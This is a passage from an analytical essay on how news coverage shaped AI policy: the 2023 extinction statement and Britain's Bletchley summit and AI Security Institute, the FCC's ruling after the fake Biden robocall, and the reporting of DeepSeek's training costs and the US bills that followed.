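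The sentence made no claim about what any existing system could do, and gave no probability, date or account of how extinction might happen. The organisers kept it short to "open up discussion", because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The brevity presumably also made it easier for people who disagreed about the details to sign.

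The statement was also easy to exaggerate. Two dangers can deserve similar priority without being equally likely, since an improbable disaster may merit attention if it would kill everyone. The Center's own headline blurred this distinction by putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The next morning, *The Times* reported that experts feared a threat "as great" as nuclear war or a pandemic, and the *Daily Mail* and the *i* said AI could wipe out humanity, according to Guernsey Press' *What the papers say* (2023). Several other papers led with a row over Boris Johnson's WhatsApp messages.

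Prime Minister Rishi Sunak reposted the statement on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He told broadcasters that "People will be concerned by the reports that AI poses an existential risk" and that he wanted to reassure them, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. Politicians rarely acknowledge so openly that they are responding to news reports because they expect the reports to worry people.

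### What the government had already planned

Sunak's government had begun much of its AI work before the extinction statement made the front pages. In March 2023 it announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. It also published a white paper that left AI regulation to existing regulators. On 24 April it gave the taskforce £100 million.

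That money was mostly meant to help Britain build and use AI. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* promised spending on infrastructure and public service procurement, with the first pilots in public services within six months. The announcement mentioned safety throughout, but largely as a way to win people's trust so that they would adopt the technology.

Sunak had also heard the extinction argument in person when he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street on 24 May. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), says they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", and describes Britain as well placed to lead international talks on safety. Altman and Hassabis signed the extinction statement six days later, so newspaper coverage of that statement can't have introduced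 Sunak to the idea.

An earlier warning, the March open letter that called for a pause in AI development, may have mattered more. Dragos Tudorache, who was helping to steer the European Union's AI law through the European Parliament, said Sunak began sounding the alarm in earnest only after that letter. Before it, he said, everyone in British government was "asleep at the wheel", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). Tudorache was defending a rival approach to regulation, and his account gives the government too little credit for the taskforce.

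### From the front pages to Bletchley Park

The UK government announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement. *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* refers to the statement near the top, saying that "Last week dozens of leading experts warned" that AI could endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons might. It also mentions the Downing Street meeting and the taskforce, and says the summit would build on recent discussions at the G7 and two other international forums.

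Officials may have been discussing a summit before 30 May, but the plan seems to have been at an early stage when it was announced, since the announcement promised a meeting "this autumn" and named no venue. Matt Clifford, a technology investor whom Sunak later chose as one of his two representatives for the event, told MPs on 8 November that he had arrived in the department only ten weeks earlier.

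In an interview with TalkTV, Clifford discussed what AI might be able to do within two years. The National (2023) reported that systems were on track to become powerful enough to "kill many humans" in that time, hours before Sunak flew to Washington. The IET, an engineering institution, reported that Clifford then said such headlines did not reflect his views. The timing must have been awkward for a government about to announce a safety summit, but no official document seems to rely on the two-year claim.

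Sunak was still cautious that month. When an interviewer asked if he believed there was an existential risk, he talked about jobs and misuse by "bad actors", according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*.

Over the summer, the taskforce changed more than the prime minister's language did. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* listed safety research first among the taskforce's duties. In September, ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its role in evaluating the riskiest systems. They also gave it an advisory board that included Bengio and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The ministerial statement, the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), still included public sector uses of AI among the taskforce's jobs, but listed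 them last.

In his 26 October speech, published as Sunak (2023), *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak described the £100 million as "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world", although in April the same sum had also been for procurement and adoption. He read out the extinction statement and argued that when so many developers warned of such risks, leaders had "a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". He then announced an AI Safety Institute.

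Sunak added caveats to the quotation. He called loss of control the "most unlikely but extreme" case, said nobody needed to lose sleep over it and noted that some experts thought it would never happen. The headline of The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* left out these caveats and attributed the warning to Sunak. The press had made the statement famous and was now covering Sunak's use of it.

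Officials gave other reasons for the summit's focus. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said Sunak had chosen existential risk to avoid duplicating work in forums such as the G7. Clifford told MPs that the reason was the next generation of models, which he expected to cost 10 to 100 times as much to train as GPT-4 and to have abilities that their makers could not predict. His long explanation, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), does not mention the extinction statement. Observers also saw political motives, describing an unpopular prime minister who wanted international influence after Brexit and investment from AI companies.

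The documents suggest that news coverage influenced the timing of the summit and provided a justification for it, and that it probably helped shift the taskforce's focus from AI adoption towards safety. This interpretation would be wrong if officials had drafted a summit plan in April. The coverage did not lead to the first £100 million in funding, the meetings with companies or the decision against new legislation.

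### The summit and the institute it left behind

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. They also agreed to produce a scientific report, with Bengio as chair, and South Korea and France agreed to host later summits. In a separate session without China, nine AI developers agreed to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release.

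None of this was binding. When Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked whether the developers had promised access, Clifford called it "a non-binding agreement" and said in theory they could "walk away from it tomorrow".

The institute has outlasted both the headlines and a change of governing party, which is the strongest argument that the attention did some good. Its technical staff can check companies' capability claims, which no official in the Senate hearing room could do. Emran Mian, the senior official responsible, told the committee that companies were under commercial pressure to release models quickly and should not be left to evaluate themselves. He also said the government would continue funding at £100 million to the end of the decade.

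The government later renamed it the AI Security Institute. In 2026 it tests advanced models before and after release, studies ways of reducing the risks and publishes some of the results. In a recent comparison, the institute found that leading open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A figure like that is more useful than most headlines about AI to a minister deciding how long Britain has to prepare for a new hacking ability.

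The institute has also run large experiments, published in *Science*, on how chatbots persuade people. In October 2026 it was evaluating the newest models and working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute "highly effective". They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but their source is the annual report of the department that sponsors the institute. Several other countries' institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, the British institute's free software for testing models, which is better evidence that the institute is useful.

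The institute's main weakness, which dates from Bletchley, is that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their reviews, and Britain lost access for 17 days. The government is now considering stronger legal protections against AI risks, including ways to identify and report serious incidents. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

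### The argument that extinction coverage distracted from present harms

Critics complained in 2023 that extinction stories served AI companies. A *Nature* editorial that June argued that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Critics also complained that the stories drew attention from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions, disinformation and job losses. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that existential risk often overshadowed these harms in policy fights and moved attention away from enforcing existing laws.

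Sunak's October speech partly supports the critics. He cited developers' warnings as a reason to act, but cited uncertainty about the technology as a reason not to legislate, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". The companies got a government that took their technology very seriously and asked them for voluntary cooperation. Tudorache said it made no sense to see a substantial risk and "do nothing about it". His criticism was unfair to the institute, but he was right that the government had not legislated.

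But extinction coverage did not cause the light-touch policy, because the white paper had set it out two months before the statement. The coverage may have helped Sunak defend the policy by making a summit and an institute look like a sufficient response. The American response also counts against a simple version of the complaint, because President Biden's government heard the same warning and its executive order of 30 October gave much more weight to bias, jobs and national security.

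In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) replied to the *Nature* editorial. He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously, so dismissing the risk requires a very strong case. He also asked why governments should not deal with both kinds of risk. This is a good argument against ignoring extinction warnings, but it does less to answer the complaint about distraction. Price accepts that time and money are finite, and his principle alone does not determine how a department should divide them.

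Officials denied that they had neglected present harms. Mian told MPs that the supposed conflict had been "massively oversold", and Clifford said that one of the institute's demonstrations at the summit concerned bias. It showed a model giving less ambitious advice when cues suggested that the person asking was working class. But the two men were defending their own event, and Clifford acknowledged that it had focused on catastrophic risk. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, while accepting that catastrophe could not be ruled out.

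#### Experiments on the public

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the distraction argument on members of the public in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics.

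Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Study 1: 3,000 people, US | Study 2: 3,000 people, half UK, half US | Study 3: 4,800 people, US |
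|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not measured | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not measured | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe and did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so. This fits *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people and found that public concern rises when messages are about nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

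Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 points towards distraction, and it narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance after the adjustment (p = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi tried to repeat it with a larger sample and found no effect. But Study 2 was the only experiment with British participants, and the repeat used only Americans. I still think chance is the more likely explanation, given how many outcomes they measured, but the published averages do not rule out a difference between the countries.

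The paper's title slightly overstates its results. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

#### Why this does not settle the question for ministers

Survey participants can give every risk a high score, but a minister has one summit agenda, a limited number of officials and a fixed budget. Giving more to one risk can therefore leave less for another, even if nobody has become less concerned about the second. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals but don't settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

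Ministers also got their information differently from the participants, who read five headlines in one sitting. Sunak talked to the heads of the AI companies, appointed advisers who shared some of their concerns and watched the story run for months. He was also reacting to what he thought the public would feel. If voters were more worried about their jobs than about extinction, as these experiments suggest, a minister who judged public opinion by the front pages would have misread it.

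A proper test of the critics' claim would track where officials and money went, and the British record allows only a partial check. Regulators kept working on present uses of AI in 2023. The Competition and Markets Authority published an initial review of foundation models in September, and the medicines regulator published a plan for AI in medical devices. The taskforce's documents show its work shifting from helping public services adopt AI to testing AI for danger, which is not the trade-off critics had in mind. They can't show what work ministers might have started on bias or employment if those had been on the front pages of 31 May instead.

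## The fake Biden call and the FCC's ruling on AI voices, 2024

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people in the state got a call or voicemail in which a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's told them not to vote on Tuesday. Less than three weeks later, on 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) announced a binding ruling that the federal law on robocalls, or automated calls that play a recorded or artificial voice, already covered voices made with AI. The FCC did not face the problem Sunak had raised, of how to write sensible laws for a technology nobody fully understood, because it could apply a law Congress had passed in 1991.

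### The calls and the first reports

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, planned the calls. He had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals for the Democratic nomination. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's, to get people's attention. Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician, turned the script into audio for $150 with software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. On Sunday evening a calling firm dialled 9,581 numbers to play the recording. The message told Democrats to "save" their vote for November, falsely implying that voting in the primary would use it up.

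Kramer also faked the caller ID so that the calls appeared to come from a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was running a campaign to write in Biden's name because Biden was not on the ballot. Puzzled strangers started calling the former chair that evening, who complained to the state attorney general's office at 9:11 the next morning.

NBC News broke the story on 22 January, according to CBS News' *Fake Biden robocall encourages voters to skip New Hampshire Democratic primary*. The version in NBC10 Boston's *Fake Joe Biden robocall tells New Hampshire Democrats not to vote* (2024) was careful, calling the voice "an apparent imitation or digital manipulation" without guessing at the software or the culprit. It also said a prominent Democrat was planning to complain to the attorney general, so the state would have heard about the calls within hours even without the coverage.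 The state announced its investigation that day in the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024), which mentions complaints but no news report.

Kramer seems to have wanted coverage. He told investigators that he picked that phone number partly because its owner had contacts in the media, and he told the Associated Press (2024) that the calls were meant as a wake-up call about AI. This does not fit well with his behaviour at the time. On the Monday morning he sent Carpenter a link to an article about the calls with the message "shhhhhhh", and he stayed silent for weeks. He later told an interviewer that without him the regulations "would have never changed".

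### From the calls to the ruling

The official response moved quickly:

- **22 January:** New Hampshire announced its investigation.
- **31 January:** Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the FCC, proposed treating AI-generated voices as "artificial" under the robocall law.
- **2 February:** The commissioners voted for the proposal unanimously.
- **6 February:** New Hampshire identified a Texas company, Life Corporation, as the source of the calls and ordered it to stop breaking the state's election laws. The FCC sent a cease-and-desist letter to Lingo Telecom, a Texas phone company that had put many of the calls on the network.
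- **8 February:** The FCC published the ruling, which took effect at once.

News reports dated the decision to 8 February, but the FCC's ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), gives 2 February as the date of adoption. The commissioners therefore voted four days before the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) publicly identified the source of the calls, and three weeks before news reports named Kramer.

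#### What the ruling did

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 prohibits most calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the recipient has agreed to them beforehand. Congress did not define either adjective. The FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking the words, so a caller who uses one needs consent. Telemarketers need that consent in writing. The message must also begin by stating who is responsible for it, and a sales call must offer a way to opt out of further calls.

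Callers who break these rules can face FCC fines of more than $23,000 per call, and recipients can sue them for up to $1,500 per call, according to Swenson's (2024) Associated Press report, *It seems like something from the far-off future*. State attorneys general can sue as well.

The FCC's ruling still allows some robocalls with AI voices, such as automated pharmacy reminders that customers have agreed to receive. But the agency titled its press release "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", and news outlets reported a ban. Lawyers pointed out the exception the next day, in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), among other places. The exaggeration began with the agency and reached the public through reporters, the direction of influence that Bennett described.

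The ruling also mattered less to the Biden call than the headlines implied, because the call played a recording and the law already restricted prerecorded calls, at least those to mobile phones. In 2023 the FCC had used the same law to fine two men more than $5 million for robocalls made in 2020, which involved no AI and tried to frighten Black voters away from voting by mail.

#### Why it could be so quick

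A declaratory ruling avoids the slow steps of making a new rule because it only interprets existing law. The agency can apply it from the day of release. The FCC had used this method before to bring new technology under the Act. In 2015, for example, it ruled that the law's protections against junk faxes covered faxes that arrive as email.

A declaratory ruling works only where the law already covers the subject, as it plainly did here. Senator Ernest Hollings had said in 1991 that the FCC would have the flexibility to deal with future technologies, and in 2023 a federal appeals court had described an artificial voice as including a humanlike sound "originated by artificial intelligence". The FCC could not have used such a ruling to make a television station label an AI-generated advertisement, because it had no rule on the subject to interpret.

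A quick interpretation is also less durable than a statute, because a later commission can read the law differently. In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that federal trial judges do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation in lawsuits under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act.

### Whether the FCC would have ruled anyway

The FCC had written down most of its conclusion two months before the calls. In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2023), a notice of inquiry dated 16 November 2023, the FCC said that the ban on artificial voices "encompasses current AI technologies that generate human voices". In a later paragraph, it said more tentatively that voice cloning "appear[s]" to be covered. It also asked whether AI might disrupt elections and whether callers might mimic public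 officials.

The one real question the inquiry left open was whether an AI that converses as well as a human agent might escape the rules on artificial voices. On 16 January, five days before the Biden calls, 26 State Attorneys General (2024) urged the FCC to treat any AI-generated human voice as artificial. The ruling did so, relying on a 2020 decision about call centres whose staff play recorded clips instead of speaking. The Biden call had no bearing on this question because it was a recording and couldn't hold a conversation. No commenter opposed the FCC's conclusions.

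The proposal of 31 January, reprinted by Telecompetitor (2024), cites the inquiry and the attorneys general. It mentions callers who imitate political candidates but does not name New Hampshire. The ruling, however, cites an Associated Press report on the fake Biden call in a footnote, alongside a July 2023 ABC News story about scammers who clone the voices of people's relatives. In a separate statement, Commissioner Geoffrey Starks described the calls at length and cited Reuters.

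Starks also cited spring 2023 articles by CNN and the *Washington Post* about parents who thought they had heard their children begging for help. He had already cited the CNN story in November, when he wrote that a mother in Arizona "believes" scammers had cloned her daughter's voice. In February he presented such calls as examples of voice cloning without that caution, although a frightened parent can mistake an actor's voice for their child's. The extortion stories probably did more than the New Hampshire story to put voice cloning on the FCC's agenda. Federal Trade Commission warnings also helped, as did the executive order in which Biden asked the FCC to examine AI in robocalls, two weeks before the agency opened its inquiry.

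So Kramer was almost certainly wrong that the regulations would never have changed. The story probably affected when they changed. Agencies usually take months to act on even an uncontroversial inquiry, but Rosenworcel made her proposal 15 days after the FCC stopped taking comments on 16 January. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024) described the proposal as "seemingly in response to" both the calls and the attorneys general, and the dates alone are not enough to tell which prompted it. A draft ruling from before 21 January would show that the story mattered very little. Without one, a fair guess is that the story brought the ruling forward by some months, which included a presidential campaign.

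News coverage of the fake Biden call hurried the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which was nearly ready to act, but did little to move the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees campaign finance and was divided. In 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen had petitioned the FEC to act against deliberately deceptive AI in campaign advertisements. One commissioner, Allen Dickerson, complained that such petitions could be a way to "drive press coverage", according to Smith (2024), in *New Hampshire robocalls stir up new firestorm over artificial intelligence*. Like the FCC, the FEC had a proposal before it when the Biden story broke, but its members disagreed about whether to act. It took until September 2024 to say that the existing ban on fraudulently impersonating candidates applied whatever technology was involved.

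### What happened to Kramer and Lingo

Reporters did identify Kramer to the public. On 23 February Carpenter gave NBC News his text messages, call logs and payment records for *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024), and Kramer admitted his role three days later. Investigators knew before the press did, since the FCC cites Life Corporation's answers to a subpoena, dated 7 February, as evidence that Kramer was the client.

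On 23 May the FCC proposed to fine Kramer $6 million and Lingo $2 million. Neither fine depended on the AI voice, as Cooley (2024) noted. The FCC accused Kramer of violating the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids faking a caller ID to defraud or cause harm. It verified 3,000 of the calls, proposed $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. It accused Lingo of wrongly vouching for the number through the system that phone companies use to certify caller ID. Rosenworcel said that month that the February ruling "matters" because it let states go after such callers, though the FCC did not need the ruling to propose these fines.

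Lingo settled in August 2024 for $1 million and promised to check its customers more carefully. In April 2025, state attorneys general wrote to it again in a notice from the Anti-Robocall Multistate Task Force (2025). Kramer never formally answered the FCC, which confirmed his fine in September 2024 with one commissioner dissenting.

New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of all of them in June 2025. The defence argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, that the message never gave Biden's name, and that Biden was not a declared candidate there (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Kramer also said he would not pay the FCC.

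### Proposals for disclosure

The FCC could issue its declaratory ruling quickly largely because it relied on existing law. The agency moved more slowly on two further proposals Rosenworcel made in 2024, which would have required new rules. One would have made callers disclose that they were using AI. She announced it in July, and the FCC published it for comment in September.

The other proposal, which Rosenworcel made in May 2024, would have required broadcasters and cable and satellite companies to say on air when a political advertisement contained AI-generated content. It would not have banned such content, and it did not cover advertisements on social media. In July the FCC voted three to two, along party lines, to ask for comments on it. The Republican chair of the Federal Election Commission objected that political advertising was his agency's responsibility. Neither proposal had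 become a rule by January 2025, when President Trump returned to office and made Brendan Carr chairman of the FCC. Carr had voted against the advertising proposal.

The February 2024 ruling survived longer, though opponents have since tried to get around it. In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let political campaigns make robocalls to mobile phones without consent, including calls with AI voices. Writing for the National Consumer Law Center, Rouzer (2026) warned in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* that approval could spread deepfakes just before the November elections. Senator Chuck Schumer of New York also objected. An FCC spokesperson told Reuters the agency had "zero plans" to act, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026), and the ruling was still in force on 28 October. By asking for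 a waiver, the Club for Growth assumed that the consent rule applies to AI voices.

### A person using a tool

Reports of the New Hampshire calls generally described AI as a tool that a person had used, which is close to a technical description. Early stories said that somebody had imitated the president, and later ones said that a consultant had written a script and a magician had fed it to some software. In the Associated Press' *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall* (2024), Carpenter, the magician, said, "I created the gun. I didn't shoot it."

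That probably made the legal remedy easier to see. The robocall law regulates callers, and these stories involved a caller from the first day, even before anyone knew his name. The chatbot stories of 2023 described programs that declared love or taught themselves chemistry, which no statute covers.

But the wording can't have been the main reason. A robocall has a caller however journalists describe it, and an agency was already responsible for robocalls. In 2023 Blumenthal had used a clone of his voice to show the Senate just as plainly what a person could do with the same kind of tool, and Congress passed nothing. Looser language did no harm at the FCC either. Rosenworcel said in her statement that the technology "can trick us", and the ruling she issued with it was still about callers and consent.

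The emphasis on AI may even have led people towards the wrong remedy. The FCC issued the fines over the faked phone number, although the call became famous for its cloned voice. Dickerson argued in 2023 that if a law forbids a fraud, "it shouldn't matter how the fraud is accomplished", and the case against Kramer supports this.

Describing AI as a tool also tends to leave out the company that made it. The FCC found that Carpenter had used ElevenLabs' software, but neither the ruling nor the fines imposed anything on ElevenLabs. In its November inquiry, the FCC had asked whether AI developers should be accountable if they release tools without adequate safeguards, but the ruling did not answer that question.

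## DeepSeek's reported training cost and the bills of early 2025

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that grew out of High-Flyer, a firm that uses machine learning to trade shares. In late December 2024 it released a language model called V3. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. A week later American technology shares fell sharply, and two days after that a senator introduced a bill to cut American AI off from China. Journalists attributed the alarm mainly to cost, because DeepSeek had apparently matched the best American companies for less than $6 million.

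News coverage was largely accurate about R1's capabilities but wrong about its cost. In DeepSeek's tests, published in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in an American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. On graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%.

### What the $5.6 million covered

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the training cost from the number of GPU hours used, assuming that renting an Nvidia H800 chip costs $2 an hour. A GPU hour is one graphics processing unit, the kind of chip used to train AI, running for one hour.

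| Stage of training | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training, which turns the model into a usable assistant | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 2,048 chips in less than two months. In the sentence after the total, it explained that the sum covered only the official training of V3 and left out "prior research and ablation experiments". Ablation experiments change one part of a design to see what it contributes. The exclusion would also cover failed runs, and the sum does not include salaries or chip purchases. DeepSeek ran the training on its own cluster, so the $2 was an assumed rent, not a price it paid.

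DeepSeek stated these conditions plainly, but it also advertised the number, writing that its "total training costs amount to only $5.576M". A reader who stopped there could understandably have misread the figure.

The reported 2.8 million hours are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimated about 2.5 million from V3's size and the amount of text DeepSeek trained it on. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, which accounts for much of its efficiency.

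A fair comparison is between final training runs. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta used 30.84 million GPU hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, on H100 chips that exchange data faster than the H800, and the result was no better than V3. At $2 an hour, Meta's run would have cost about $62 million, or 11 times as much as DeepSeek's. That is a large saving, but much smaller than the one suggested by comparing DeepSeek's $5.6 million with everything an American company spends on developing a model.

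### How the figure changed in the news

Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, a *Fortune* article of 28 January, wrote that DeepSeek had trained "its R1 model, released in December" for less than $6 million. The figure and the month both belonged to V3. Meyer did mention the most important condition, that the sum excluded research and experimentation. Many other readers were told neither the condition nor the correct model. Five months later SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* still described a model that "cost only a fraction to build".

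DeepSeek first published a training cost for R1 in September 2025, in the *Nature* paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025). Training R1 from the V3 base model took 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed rental price. That figure excludes the cost of the base model and of preparatory experiments on a smaller model with different chips. Including the base model brings the total to roughly $5.9 million, so the January stories had come close to the right amount by accident.

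News outlets again led with a cost figure without its conditions. CTV News' headline, *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, left out the base model, which had cost about 19 times as much as the part the headline counted. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gave the cost as $300,000 under its headline and explained lower down that this was on top of the earlier $6 million.

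The $5.6 million figure was not the full cost of DeepSeek, but corrections to it could mislead too. At the end of January, *DeepSeek Debates*, by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion to buy, with a further $944 million in operating costs. Those sums are not the cost of V3, because DeepSeek shared the servers with High-Flyer, and the two companies used them for trading, research and answering users' questions as well as for training.

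None of these errors came from anthropomorphic description. The original figure was a good technical description, presented with its method and limits. It became misleading when those were left out, as Entman's account of framing would suggest, and its precision made it look more authoritative.

### The "Sputnik moment"

DeepSeek published its cost figure a month before the market reacted. The company became more prominent in late January because R1 was free to use, its app became the most downloaded on Apple's App Store, and people could watch the model write out its reasoning. On Monday 27 January, the episode wiped more than $1 trillion off US shares, according to Meyer, though technology stocks had mostly recovered by 6 February.

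Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and ally of President Trump, called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that convinced many Americans they were losing the space race. The comparison frames American complacency as the cause, a foreign rival as the threat and a national effort as the remedy. It is inexact, since the Soviet Union had done something the United States had not, while DeepSeek had roughly matched a model that OpenAI was already selling. In *DeepSeek*, his 2025 testimony to a House science subcommittee, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared DeepSeek's January models to the best American ones of the previous summer. He thought the media coverage "out of proportion to its technical achievements".

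Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. In Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025), legislators sounded more doubtful than investors. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked whether DeepSeek was as powerful as the company claimed. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, relayed a suggestion that China might be lying, then said that if the technology was valid, it was good news because American companies could build on it.

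Several people read the event as proof of what they already believed. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, blamed Biden's AI policies. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said it showed that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's order on AI safety. Trump had revoked the order on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, so the release could only have served as a justification after the fact. Meyer also pointed out that China had extensive AI safety regulations of its own, which undermines the idea that American companies fell behind because only they had rules.

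### The official responses

| Date in 2025 | Measure | Main argument for it | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Hawley's decoupling bill | Rivalry with China | Apparently not enacted |
| 7 February | LaHood and Gottheimer's bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices | Data security | Apparently not enacted, though a narrower Pentagon ban became law |
| 9 April | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | Military and supercomputing uses of chips | Took effect, then loosened |
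| 16 April | House committee report | Data security, censorship, copying and chips | No legal force |
| 25 June | No Adversarial AI Act | Data security and foreign control | Apparently not enacted |

#### Hawley's bill

Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who had questioned Altman at the 2023 hearing, was the only one of these legislators to cite DeepSeek's low cost in his official argument for a bill. His office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025) presented the bill as a response to a "data-harvesting, low-cost AI model" that had sent technology stocks plummeting.

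The U.S. Senate bill, *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), mentions neither DeepSeek nor cost. It would ban imports of Chinese AI, exports of American AI to China, joint research with Chinese institutions, and investment in Chinese AI companies with links to the military, surveillance or human rights abuses. Companies that broke the research ban could face fines of up to $100 million. The bill's definitions are very broad. "Technology" includes hard drives and cloud computing services, and AI includes any automated process that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", which could cover a spreadsheet.

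The framework that Hawley and Blumenthal published in September 2023 had already called for export controls to keep advanced AI models and hardware from China. Hawley's 2025 bill began with no cosponsors and no companion in the House, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senator Hawley Introduces Sweeping U.S.-China AI Decoupling Bill* (2025). Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argued that it would damage the American technical lead it was supposed to protect. Because the bill was so broad and had so little support, it looks more like a symbolic response than an attempt to legislate.

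#### The ban on government devices

Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, were responding to a different story. Feroot Security, a Canadian cybersecurity firm, had found hidden code on DeepSeek's website that could send user information to a registry run by China Mobile, a state-owned company that American regulators had barred from the US market. Confino (2025), in *A new bill would ban DeepSeek from government devices*, reported that the push for legislation followed this finding, which ABC News had covered. The sponsors based their arguments entirely on data security.

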